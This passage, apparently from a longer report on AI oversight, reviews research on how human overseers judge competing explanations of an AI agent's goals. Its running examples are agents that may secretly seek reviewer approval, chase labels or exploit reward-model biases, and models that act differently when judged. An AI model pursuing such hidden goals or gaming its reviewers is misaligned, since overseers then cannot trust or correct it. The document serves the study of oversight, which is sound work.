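A tolerance in bits corresponds to odds, so the overseer can base it on what is at stake. If overlooking the agent's real goal would be 1,000 times as bad as checking one more candidate, then any candidate with a probability above about 1 in 1,000 is worth checking, which corresponds to a tolerance of roughly ten bits. The overseer should choose the tolerance before seeing the candidates, because afterward it is easy to find a reason to exclude an unwelcome one.

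The tolerance should also be wide enough that a few unusual observations don't decide which candidates appear. Xin and colleagues prove a result of this kind for decision trees. If someone removes k of the n cases, the new best tree is still in the original Rashomon set as long as

ε ≥ 2k / (n × lowest loss)

With 200 cases and a lowest loss of 0.1, a 20% tolerance allows for the removal of any two cases. The theorem doesn't apply to goals written in words, but an overseer can run a similar check by leaving out a few decisions at a time and seeing whether a candidate outside the band becomes the best.

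An overseer could also widen the tolerance in steps, continuing as long as each step adds goals with new predictions. ArborEnum can extend a set of trees without starting again, and Heile and colleagues suggest using this to choose the tolerance.

Widening the tolerance cannot bring back G if the chosen class has no variable for the reviewer. Before scoring any candidates, the overseer should therefore list the goals that would be most dangerous to miss and check that the class can express them.

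## How people judge competing explanations of behavior

An overseer choosing between scored explanations, such as "it wants to satisfy the user's request" and "it wants the approval of whoever reviews the work," sees the scores but also has a sense of which one sounds right. Psychologists have studied that sense, mostly with explanations of people and diseases.

### Why did Lori sit there?

The closest evidence comes from *A computational framework for understanding the roles of simplicity and rational support* (Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni, 2021). In the paper's scenario, Lori arrives last at a meeting where Alice, Bob and Carol are already sitting in a single row of chairs. She likes some of them, dislikes some and doesn't care about the rest. A diagram shows which seat she takes, and the question is why she chose it.

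In Experiment 1A, 105 people each saw one of three seating plans. In one plan, Lori sat as close as possible to Alice and as far as possible from Carol. People rated how satisfying they found each of 13 explanations listed below the diagram, on a scale from 1 to 7. The explanations included "Lori wanted to sit near Alice" and "Lori wanted to sit near Alice and far from Carol".

Jern and colleagues compared the average ratings with four models:

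- **Simplicity alone.** The model represents each explanation as a small network of variables, and a larger network gets a lower score. Each additional person whose seat matters to Lori makes the network larger.
- **Rational support alone.** This is the probability that Lori would take her seat if the explanation were true. Someone she wants to be near adds e^(−kd) to a seat's utility, where d is the distance in seats and k is a constant. Someone she wants to avoid adds 1 − e^(−kd). The probability of each seat is its utility divided by the total for all open seats. This is a likelihood, so it measures fit.
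- **The Bayesian combination.** It multiplies the two scores and rescales the results so that the 13 explanations add up to 1, as in a posterior.
- **The unnormalized product.** It also multiplies simplicity by rational support, but doesn't turn the results into probabilities.

The table shows the correlation between each model's scores and the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. It includes a replication (Experiment 1B) and a later experiment about beliefs.

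| Model | 1A | 1B | 3, likes clowns | 3, dislikes clowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity alone | 0.004 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Rational support alone | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Unnormalized product | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Simplicity alone doesn't predict how people rate explanations. "Near Alice" and "far from Alice" are equally simple, but when Lori sat next to Alice, people gave the first the highest rating of all and the second the lowest. They didn't rate an explanation that didn't fit any higher for being simple. Overseers would probably react the same way to explanations at the simple end of a frontier, such as "it acts at random" in the coding agent's list.

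The gap between the last two models in Experiment 1A is harder to interpret. Rescaling the 13 products can't change their order within a seating plan. Jern and colleagues' example suggests a more important difference: people may look only at how much Lori's seat gave her and ignore how good the other seats were.

Suppose Alice and Carol sit at opposite ends of a row with five empty seats between them, and Lori sits down next to Alice. With k = 0.25, the value that fit the ratings best, the formulas above give these results:

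| Lori wants to sit … | Utility of her seat | Probability that she takes it |
|---|---|---|
| near Alice | 0.78 | 31% |
| near Alice and far from Carol | 1.49 | 30% |
| near Alice and near Carol | 1.07 | 21% |

If Lori wants to be near both women, all five seats are about equally good, so her choice is barely more likely than the 20% expected from chance. But she gets more utility from her seat than she would if she only wanted to be near Alice. People in the experiment rated explanations like this much higher than the Bayesian model predicted.

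This could mislead someone who reads a list of goals. In the earlier example, the agent earned 100% of the possible reward under the goal "The agent wants to reply to every ticket", although that goal predicted its choices no better than a coin toss. An overseer who asks only whether the agent got what it supposedly wanted would find that goal a satisfying explanation. A display should therefore show what else the agent could have done under each goal, and how likely its actual action was under that goal.

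The 0.87 is also weaker evidence of a preference for simplicity than it seems. Because utilities are added, a second reason nearly doubles the utility in the table without making Lori's choice any more probable. Multiplying by simplicity may help mainly because it cancels this effect.

When Lori sat next to Alice, people rated "near Alice" 1 point higher than "near Alice, but far from Bob and Carol", although her seat was the best one under both explanations. In Experiment 1B, where 85 people saw all three seating plans, the difference was 0.64 points. People therefore seem to slightly prefer the simpler explanation when both fit. A second statistical analysis did not confirm this difference, but it compared how ratings changed from one seating plan to another, which does not isolate the effect of simplicity.

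In Experiment 2, 45 people wrote their own explanations, and all but six of these matched one of the 13 on the list. This suggests that the researchers had not left out an obvious candidate. The result is weaker evidence that a list of AI goals would be complete, because a row of chairs allows far fewer possible explanations than an AI system's behavior does.

### Explanations about beliefs

In Experiment 3, 100 people were asked why visitors to a show had chosen their seats. A clown, an acrobat and a magician would each perform on one of three stages. Participants learned that a visitor either liked or disliked clowns, depending on the condition. The 13 explanations differed in what the visitor believed about who would be on which stage.

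Rational support alone now predicted the ratings best, and adding simplicity made the predictions worse. People did not seem to mind longer explanations, such as "he believed the clown would be on stage A, the magician on B and the acrobat on C" instead of "he believed the clown would be on stage A". A follow-up with different stories gave similar results. Jern and colleagues suggest that readers fill in what an explanation leaves out, so the short and long versions seem equally complete.

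For an AI system, such beliefs are part of the planner. A description-length score penalizes every belief, but a human reader may not. Readers could then too easily defend a favorite goal by attributing mistaken beliefs to the system. But the extra beliefs in this experiment were mostly irrelevant to the visitor's choice, so it doesn't show how people would treat a belief that explains away evidence against a goal.

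The wording of an explanation can affect how people judge it even when the content stays the same. Jern and colleagues describe a study by Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo in which a woman screams at her boss and hits him. People were more satisfied with an explanation that cited a named condition, such as "Depathy", than with one that cited an unnamed condition or a general tendency to behave that way. Similarly, "the model is a reward hacker" may seem like a better explanation than a plain description of the same habit.

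### How much is one cause worth?

People favor simpler explanations in some settings. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) had participants play a doctor on a planet with 750 aliens, one of whom had two symptoms. A single disease could cause both symptoms, or two other diseases could cause one each. When participants knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

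That choice is sensible because one disease is usually more likely than two. Lombrozo therefore told 144 other people how many aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 of the 750 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 250 and 220 had the other two diseases. If the diseases are independent, about 250 × 220 / 750 = 73 aliens have both of the others, so the pair is the more likely explanation. Still, 61% of people chose the single disease, and 39% did so when the pair was ten times as likely as the single disease.

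As a group, people responded to the frequencies about as much as they should have, but they started with a bias toward the single disease. They acted as if the odds of the single disease over the pair were about four times what the frequencies implied (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). A factor of four is two bits, the same as the margin between the label and the solved problem in the support agent's log. In another experiment, 108 people watched individual cases on a screen instead of reading totals, and the bias was closer to a factor of two, or one bit.

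The second group also estimated how common each disease was. When the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, people who still chose the single disease estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was 7%. Choosing an explanation seems to have distorted their memory of the evidence. An overseer who has settled on a simple goal as the explanation should therefore reread the log before making a decision.

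Lombrozo then tried two ways to weaken the bias, using the version with 73 and 50 aliens. Asking for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one reduced the share of people who chose the single disease from 61% to 46%, a drop that could be due to chance. Telling people directly how many aliens had each pair of diseases reduced the share to 17%.

This is a reason to show overseers each candidate's total as well as its separate scores for fit and simplicity. With only the two scores, overseers would have to combine them themselves, much as Lombrozo's participants had to combine the frequencies. Unlike those frequencies, which were facts, a goal's total depends on the language of the explanation. The display would have to make that clear, or the total could seem more certain than it is.

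### When people want more causes

People seem to prefer fuller explanations for everyday events. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations that combined several causes, even when some of the added causes were false.

In one experiment, 90 people rated answers to six questions, such as why China's population was growing despite the one-child policy. The researchers wrote two answers to each question with different causes, and a third that combined them. Each person saw one of the three answers to each question. Of the 90 people, 75 gave the combined answers higher ratings on average. One of the causes given for China's population growth was a fall in the death rate, which had actually risen slightly.

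Lombrozo's participants had to diagnose a patient, and each disease was certain to produce its symptoms, so adding a third disease would have explained nothing more. Population growth, by contrast, has many causes, and each additional one makes it seem more inevitable. People who rate explanations of population growth may also assume the claims are true and judge only how complete the explanation is.

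In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2019) tested whether people's preference for simple explanations depends on how the causes are related to what they explain. They gave 544 adults one simple and one complex explanation and varied that relationship.

| What the two causes explain | Preference |
|---|---|
| two separate effects | strongly for one cause |
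| one effect that needs both | modestly for one cause |
| one effect that either could produce alone | for two causes |

So the structure of the task can reverse the preference. When the researchers also specified how common the causes were and how reliably they worked, and matched these figures across the explanations, the preference for one cause weakened and the preference for two sometimes reversed. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* similarly reports that in experiments with 2,820 people, the preference for simple causes often shrank or reversed once participants had statistics.

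The support agent's case resembles the last row of the table. Wanting the label and wanting to solve the problem could each explain a solved ticket. Overseers may therefore prefer "it wants both" to either goal alone, although nothing in the log supports the second goal once they have accepted the first. Lori's choice of seat had the same structure, but people slightly preferred the shorter explanation for it, so structure can't be the only factor.

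Five experiments in Zemla (2023) found that people care less about an explanation having few causes when it describes how those causes work. Lim and Oppenheimer, in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event itself. The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* suggests that people have learned from experience that social events tend to have several causes.

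People may also use complexity as a shortcut for judging fit. *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* argues that people consider simple explanations more plausible in advance but expect complex ones to fit the data better. In its experiments, people preferred simplicity less strongly when outcomes were partly random and when the system was social instead of physical. An AI agent that works with customers is arguably both random and social, so overseers might think a complex explanation fits better than it does. An explicit fit score should help correct this.

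People may also judge simplicity differently from the score. Pacer and Lombrozo's *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* reports four experiments in which people's preferences depended on how many causes an explanation left unexplained, not on the total number of causes. By this standard, the model that exploited about 50 biases of reward models has a simple explanation, because one goal accounts for all its habits, even if listing them takes pages.

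None of these studies let people search an open-ended space of explanations. *Paradoxical parsimony* (2024) criticizes earlier research for offering people only a few choices or failing to measure complexity systematically. Estimates such as Lombrozo's two bits per cause may not hold for every list of goals.

### Short and full explanations of machines

With software agents, the preferred length also depends on the case. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied agents programmed with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, so the researcher could generate explanations directly from the program. A full explanation lists every relevant belief, goal and preference. A contrastive explanation answers "why did you do this instead of that?" and leaves out whatever both options have in common.

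For example, suppose a robot mixes pancake batter by hand. The full explanation is that it wants to make the mix, wants to make pancakes and has no mixer. The contrastive explanation is only that it has no mixer.

The analysis covered 104 people, who read about this robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. Some people received full explanations, some contrastive ones and some none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions side by side. They preferred the contrastive version in two situations and the full version in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two.

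People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more (median ratings of 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5) than people who received full explanations (3.0 and 3.17), but neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation.

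Preferences may have changed because the contrast sometimes answered the wrong question. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. This explains why it didn't toss the pancake in the air, but someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment would want to know that the first side was ready.

A contrastive explanation can leave out a goal that both options would have served. Someone asked why they are mixing pancake batter by hand rather than by machine might answer "I have no mixer", which doesn't mention the goal of making pancakes. To learn about goals, an overseer should ask about an alternative that would serve some of the candidate goals but not others. For example, the overseer could ask why the support agent asked a customer for a file when it could have fixed the problem.

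*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) also found that the best explanation depended on the situation. Its 698 participants, surveyed in 2022, each read about one decision by an AI system, such as a loan denial, a diagnosis or a movie recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it. Complete explanations, which listed all the causes, ranked highest overall for trust, usefulness and ease of understanding.

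After being denied a loan, people preferred to learn what would have changed the result, or how they differed from an applicant who got a loan. When people were warned that they would arrive late, a comparison with their usual trip did about as well as the complete explanation. An overseer with a specific decision to make may similarly care most about the facts that would change it.

The rankings also reflected what people already believed. In written comments, 135 of the 698 justified their rankings by naming a factor they considered important or irrelevant, such as income in a loan decision. Overseers who expect a model to be helpful could likewise favor the goal that confirms their expectation. Writing down their expectations before seeing the candidates would at least make this easier to notice.

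A shorter explanation is not always better, even when people need to act on it easily. Domnich and colleagues analyzed 206 people's ratings of 30 explanations of the form "if this had been different, the result would have changed". Satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested change was feasible and whether people believed it would work. The researchers conclude that complexity was largely independent of the other qualities.

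That conclusion partly reflects how they measured complexity. Their scale ran from −2 for "too simple" to +2 for "too complex", with 0 as ideal. Satisfaction can therefore depend heavily on complexity by peaking near the middle and falling toward both ends, a pattern an ordinary correlation would miss. In their charts, satisfied people mostly gave ratings near 0, while dissatisfied people more often chose the extremes. Ratings also varied with medical background and experience with machine learning, so a length that suits the public may not suit a safety team.

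### Liking an explanation and predicting with it

Someone can find an explanation satisfying, believe it is true, or use it to predict correctly what a system will do next. Most of the studies above measured only satisfaction or trust, but an overseer needs correct predictions. The few studies that measured more than one of these outcomes show that an explanation can do well on one and poorly on another.

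Domnich and colleagues summarize two studies, with opposite results, of explanations that describe what would have changed an AI system's decision. Van der Waa and colleagues found that such explanations increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions compared with simpler approaches. Wang and Yin found that such explanations improved people's predictions on test cases without reliably increasing their confidence or trust in the model. A company that chose explanations by user ratings could therefore pick the less informative kind.

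People can believe an explanation because they find it satisfying rather than because the evidence supports it. Jern and colleagues report that Douven and Mirabile found people's agreement with an explanation depended more on how good they thought it was than on how probable they had rated it.

A satisfying explanation can even lead people to contradict the rules of probability. In a study by Leddo, Abelson and Gross, people asked why a student had chosen Dartmouth College rated "he wanted a prestigious college and Dartmouth had a good course in his subject" as more probable than "he wanted a prestigious college" alone. Both reasons together cannot be more probable than the first alone, because the first is true whenever both are. The second reason made the choice easier to understand, and people seem to have mistaken this for probability. Overseers could make the same mistake with "It wants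 the label and wants to keep refunds low."

Another problem with using trust as a measure is that more trust is not always better. It was a good result in Winikoff's study because the robot and the drone both worked properly. If either had been pursuing the wrong goal, an explanation that increased trust would have done harm. Winikoff did not include such a system or ask people to predict what the agents would do next.

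Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose better measures for explanations of a robot's reward function. People would first see an explanation, which could be the function itself, a simplified version or examples of the robot's behavior. They would then take four tests:

- describe in their own words what matters to the robot
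- pick the features it uses from a list and rank them
- choose which of several courses of action it would prefer
- show what they think it should do to earn the most reward

For the first two tests, the score is the number of features and rankings that the person and the robot share, divided by the number that either has. Suppose the support agent's reward depends on labels and refunds, with labels weighted more heavily, and an overseer thinks it depends on labels and speed, with labels weighted more heavily. That makes five items in total: labels, refunds, speed and the two rankings. Only labels is shared, so the overseer scores 0.2.

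For the last test, the score is

1 − (best possible reward − reward of the person's plan) / best possible reward

If the best plan earns 10 points and the overseer's plan earns 8, the score is 0.8. An overseer could therefore do badly at naming the agent's goals but still plan well for them. Sanneman and Shah expect descriptions of the reward to work better in simple settings and examples of behavior to work better in complex ones, but their paper proposes an experiment and reports no results.

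These tests measure whether people have understood the reward function in an explanation, which researchers can check because they know the function. An explanation of a real AI agent may be wrong, so researchers have to compare the overseer's predictions with what the agent does in situations where the candidate goals lead to different behavior. For the support agent, the overseer would make predictions about something like the three-day rule.

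## What happens when people are shown several options

Showing an overseer several candidate goals makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but the overseer then has to pick it out. For the coding agent, "satisfy the user's request" had a probability of about 80% and "get the reviewer's approval" about 20%, assuming the agent's goal was on the list. An overseer who sees only the first goal and accepts it will be right about 80% of the time. An overseer who sees both will be right every time if they can always recognize the correct goal, but only half the time if they pick at random.

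*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) uses the same two extremes to model how people use a list. An expert verifier is right whenever the list contains the correct answer, however long it is. A random guesser's chance of being right is the chance that the list contains the answer, divided by the length of the list. Most people are somewhere in between, so a list beats a single recommendation only if

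chance that the answer is listed × chance of picking it when it is > accuracy of the top answer

To do better than always choosing the top candidate, the coding agent's overseer would have to pick the right goal more than 80% of the time. An overseer who knows only the scores can't do that, so the list improves the choice only if the overseer knows something the scores leave out, such as what the agent's training rewarded.

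### Prediction sets

Most of the experimental evidence concerns *prediction sets*, in which a model lists several possible answers instead of only the most likely one. A method called *conformal prediction* makes these lists long enough to contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

To set this up, researchers take cases with known answers that the model has not trained on. They usually score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so a high score means the model did badly. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that is 0.85, the set for a new case contains every answer with a probability of at least 15%. Sets are therefore shorter when the model is more confident. The guarantee holds on average, and only if the new cases resemble the known ones.

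Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: identify an object in a photo that appeared for 0.22 seconds, name the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classify a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people got no help, 50 got the model's top three answers and 50 got conformal sets. The two kinds of list contained the correct answer about equally often, between 92% and 98% of the time. In the table, an effect size of 1 means that average accuracy differed by one standard deviation of people's individual scores.

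| Task | Average size of conformal sets | Top three vs. no help | Conformal sets vs. no help | Conformal sets vs. top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All of these differences except the 0.3 were statistically significant. But conformal sets helped most when they contained only one answer, which means much of the benefit came from giving people a single recommendation when the model was confident.

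The trial also had no group that always got a single recommendation. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, while people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time. The model alone also did better on the names task. On those two tasks, people who always accepted the top answer would have beaten every group in the trial, but they could not do this because Cresswell and colleagues did not show them the model's ranking.

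*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that prediction sets don't show which of their members are more credible, so the best way to use them is unclear. An unranked frontier of explanations has the same weakness, because it would show "the agent acts at random" next to "it wants to satisfy the user's request" as if both were serious candidates.

### One recommendation or several

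*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared lists with a single recommendation. In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 photos, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Twelve of each person's photos were heavily distorted, for example by blur or frost, which made the model less reliable. The table shows how often people chose the right label. The conformal sets in the last two rows contained an average of 30 and 91 labels, respectively.

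| Photos | No help | Top answer | Top ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Hard and distorted, shorter sets | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard and distorted, longer sets | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Every kind of help raised overall accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, but conformal sets raised it only three points more than a single answer did. The differences were larger for some kinds of photos. For the photos in the second row, the model's top answer was always wrong, and people who saw it did worse than people who got no help. The conformal sets still contained the right label for 90% of these photos. On easy distorted photos, where the top answer was always right, people did best with that answer alone (90%) and worst with conformal sets (80%).

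If the best-scoring goal is usually right, showing a list mostly gives overseers more chances to pick a wrong one, but if the scores are unreliable, a single recommendation can be worse than no recommendation. An overseer doesn't know in advance which is the case.

Lists may also discourage people from looking further. On undistorted photos, about 90% of the people with conformal sets and 95% of those with the top ten always chose a label from their list, while only 39% of those with a single answer accepted it every time. People with a single answer were also the most likely to mention in written comments that they browsed related labels for a better match. Staying with a longer list was partly sensible, because it was more likely to contain the right label. But an overseer who gets seven candidate goals may similarly stop trying to think of others.

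People's opinions of the displays were a poor guide to how much the displays helped. Conformal sets raised the average bonus by $0.98 and showing the top ten raised it by $0.88, but people were willing to pay slightly more for the top ten.

The most relevant comparison for overseers involved experts. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave 62 cardiologists a simulated AI system's output, either one suggested reading of a heart trace or a set of possible readings. Sets improved accuracy, with an effect size of 0.53 in complex cases and 0.67 among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. Different heart conditions can produce overlapping signs, as can different AI goals. But cardiologists have studied many cases in which doctors eventually learned the diagnosis, and nobody has comparable experience with AI systems' goals.

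### How long should the list be?

Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with sets that were slightly longer on average (2.77 answers instead of 2.49). Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger drop for hard undistorted photos. Accuracy was 74% with sets of about 8 labels and 53% with sets of about 52, but the photos with longer sets were probably also harder.

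*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) provides better evidence because it tested sets of possible answers of different lengths on the same photos. The study collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted photos into 16 categories. When the set contained the correct answer, people were more accurate with shorter sets, except on easy photos.

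Participants who could choose only from the set did better than those who could also select "Other" and give a different answer. Restricting people's choices this way works when the set nearly always contains the correct answer, but a list of goals has no such guarantee. If the right goal is on the list 60% of the time, an overseer who has to choose from it can't be right more than 60% of the time. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, also warn that a restriction can make people fail at cases they would have gotten right alone, and they found a trade-off between average accuracy and this kind of harm. A form for choosing among goals should therefore include "none of these".

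In a game about fighting wildfires, people who chose from a restricted list of actions outperformed both unaided players and the AI agent that produced the list. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play ten games each. At every step, the agent scored the possible actions from 0 to 1, and all but the highest-scoring action got a small random boost. Players could choose only actions whose scores were then within a tolerance ε of the highest-scoring action's. With ε = 0 and almost no random boost, only that action remains, and with ε = 1, players can choose anything. At the best tolerance, players scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and over 2% higher than the agent.

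This rule closely resembles a tolerance band around the lowest total description length. Straitouri and colleagues could find the best tolerance by trying many values and comparing the scores of finished games, but an overseer never gets a final score for judging a real system's goal. The tolerance would have to come from practice on models with planted goals.

A tolerance that works well on average may still work badly for some cases. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that prediction sets can improve decisions more for some groups than for others. Making the sets equally likely to contain the right answer for every group widened this gap, while making them equally long for every group reduced it. An overseer who reviews several kinds of AI systems should check that the list of explanations doesn't help much more with some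 kinds than with others.

### Advice from several models

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, presented different answers as advice from separate AI systems. Across two studies, 348 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to meet a speed date again. They made their own prediction first, then read advice from one, three or five systems and decided whether to change it. The systems were decision trees from a Rashomon set, and each was right on exactly 35 of 50 test cases.

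Three advisers led to better decisions than one on two of the three tasks, but five were no better than three. If the advisers' mistakes were independent, a majority would be right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. But the trees learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many mistakes, and the extra advisers added less information than independent ones would have.

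People relied too much on the advice when the advisers agreed, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement confused people. An overseer might similarly trust a goal too much if it appears in most of the candidate explanations, even if the same language model produced them all. A report should therefore state which candidates came from independent searches.

### Evidence for and against each goal

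The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different kind of help, *evaluative AI*, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system may filter out unlikely options or suggest new hypotheses, but it doesn't have to recommend any of them. The person chooses a hypothesis to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it, possibly in comparison with another.

For the coding agent, an overseer could select "get the reviewer's approval" and ask which decisions favor it over "satisfy the user's request" and which count against it. This would draw attention to the few decisions that distinguish the two goals, which an average fit score hides.

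Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version that uses the *weight of evidence*:

log [P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | hypothesis is false)]

Suppose the agent properly fixes a bug that nobody will review. If the probability of this is 90% under the goal about the user and 30% under the goal about the reviewer, and those are the only two possible goals, the fix adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of evidence for the goal about the user. In their experiments, people who saw this kind of evidence made more accurate decisions than people who got a recommendation or only an explanation. They also relied less on the AI, but were slightly more likely than people who got a recommendation to ignore it when it could have helped.

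*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), however, reports that evidence for and against the options did not improve people's decisions. Everyone who received evidence from the AI took longer to decide, and many looked at it only superficially. The paper still describes the framework as promising and calls for tests in specialized fields with higher stakes. Overseers may read evidence more carefully than volunteers in an experiment, but they have less time per system if they review many. Asking them to write down which of the system's decisions counts most against their preferred goal would at least make it harder to skip the evidence.

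### When equally good models disagree

An algorithm can choose among models that perform equally well. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) studied additive models with 108 users. An algorithm learned which version to show each user in one group, while a control group got no personalization. The algorithm settled on different versions for different people, but both groups reported understanding their models well.

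This doesn't show that people choose well among good models, because the algorithm chose for them. People's reports that they understand are also weaker evidence than correct predictions. Personalizing goal explanations could even be harmful, because two members of a safety team might each get an explanation that suits them and come away with different beliefs about the same agent.

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked members of the public what should happen when two equally accurate models disagree about a person, for example about whether to interview a job applicant. The options were to:

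- let a human expert decide
- train a more complex model
- give the person the good outcome
- give the person the bad outcome
- use the original model's decision
- choose at random

People preferred the human expert. They strongly opposed using the original model despite the disagreement, and they liked random choice least, although some philosophers have defended it as the fairest option. Their preferences also depended on the stakes and on whether the decision was a reward or a punishment. After learning about the disagreement, people saw the outcomes as less fair, but they did not see using a model as less fair.

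Reporting only the best explanation of an AI system's goal resembles using the original model and ignoring the other model. If the public judges the two cases alike, it would want an expert to know that the explanations disagree. But this view about fairness doesn't show that experts decide well. When two goals fit the record equally well, an expert who sees only that record has no better basis for choosing than anyone else.

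### Who controls the list?

Explanations can also conflict even when people agree on the prediction. For a rejected loan, one method might rank income as the most important factor while another ranks age first. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that popular explanation methods often disagree like this, and that practitioners often resolve the disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb. A team without a rule for choosing between goal explanations could easily do the same.

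Whoever presents the explanations can influence which one overseers accept. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, describe two credit models that make identical predictions, where the same decision is explained by gender in one model and by income and tax payments in the other. They warn that freedom to choose among equally accurate models can hide intentional discrimination. Similarly, a company that wants its AI agent approved has an incentive to present the more reassuring of two goals that fit the log equally well.

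The simplest way to steer an overseer is to leave a candidate out. A company could also remove one candidate by rewording another. For the support agent, the label explained as many tickets as the solved problem, and took 38 bits to the solved problem's 40. If someone found a 37-bit wording for the solved problem, it would dominate the label. A strict frontier would then no longer show the label, even though the company had deleted nothing and every score was correct.

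The choice of axes can have the same effect. Measuring simplicity in words instead of bits removes the label from the frontier. Adding a criterion can remove a candidate from the frontier only if that candidate tied exactly with another on all the old criteria, but it can also add new candidates. With enough criteria, nearly every candidate is on the frontier, and a worrying goal could be one of thirty candidates there.

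An extra criterion can also help. If "get the reviewer's approval" best predicts the decisions that nobody reviewed, a separate fit score for those decisions would bring it back onto the frontier. Black and colleagues recommend that developers specify, justify and document their criteria for choosing a model. An overseer could require the same for goal explanations before anyone computes a score, and ask for the full list of scored candidates, including those off the frontier. People outside the company should also be able to add candidates.

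### Too many options and the pull of the middle

*Choice overload* occurs when having more options leads to worse decisions, less satisfaction or no decision at all. The evidence for it is mixed. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments. In another meta-analysis in 2015, Alexander Chernev and colleagues found that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the decision is difficult or people don't know what they want.

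Most of this research concerns consumer choices, where people mainly try to find something they like. Still, goal explanations are complex and hard to compare, so overload seems more likely for an overseer than for a shopper. Together with the experiments on prediction sets, this favors showing two or three candidates rather than a long frontier. The other candidates could go in an appendix.

People also tend to favor the middle option in a range. In a 1992 study by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, people split evenly between a cheap camera and a more expensive one. When other participants could also choose a third, even more expensive camera, 57% picked the middle one and only 22% picked the cheapest.

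A frontier arranges its candidates from simple to complex, so it always has a middle when it contains three or more. Suppose an overseer sees only three of the coding agent's candidates:

| List shown | Candidate in the middle |
|---|---|
| acts at random; make tests pass; satisfy the user's request | make tests pass |
| make tests pass; satisfy the user's request; the same with five exceptions | satisfy the user's request |

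Replacing one extreme candidate with another changes which goal looks like a sensible compromise. But it adds no evidence about the two goals that appear in both lists, and "satisfy the user's request" remains far more probable than "make tests pass". Experiments with products suggest that overseers would be drawn to the middle candidate, but no experiment appears to have tested this on goal explanations. The effect may be weaker when a question has a right answer. Ordering the candidates by total score instead of complexity would put the best-supported goal first and probably reduce any preference for the middle.

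### From photos to goals

The people in these experiments had advantages over an overseer. Cresswell and colleagues' participants practiced on 20 examples and saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn when to trust the list. An overseer may judge dozens of AI systems without ever learning what goals any of them had.

Participants could also look at the photo themselves and judge it using knowledge that didn't come from the model's scores, such as what a broom looks like. An overseer who reads the same log used to compute the scores may have little to add.

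Guaranteeing that a list of goals includes the right one would be especially hard. Researchers could calibrate the lists on models with planted objectives, such as the 56 models in AuditBench. The guarantee would then apply to other models made by the same process, but not to a system that acquired its goal in ordinary training. Unlike a photo with one correct label, an AI agent can also have several motives at once, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and it might behave differently because someone is judging it.

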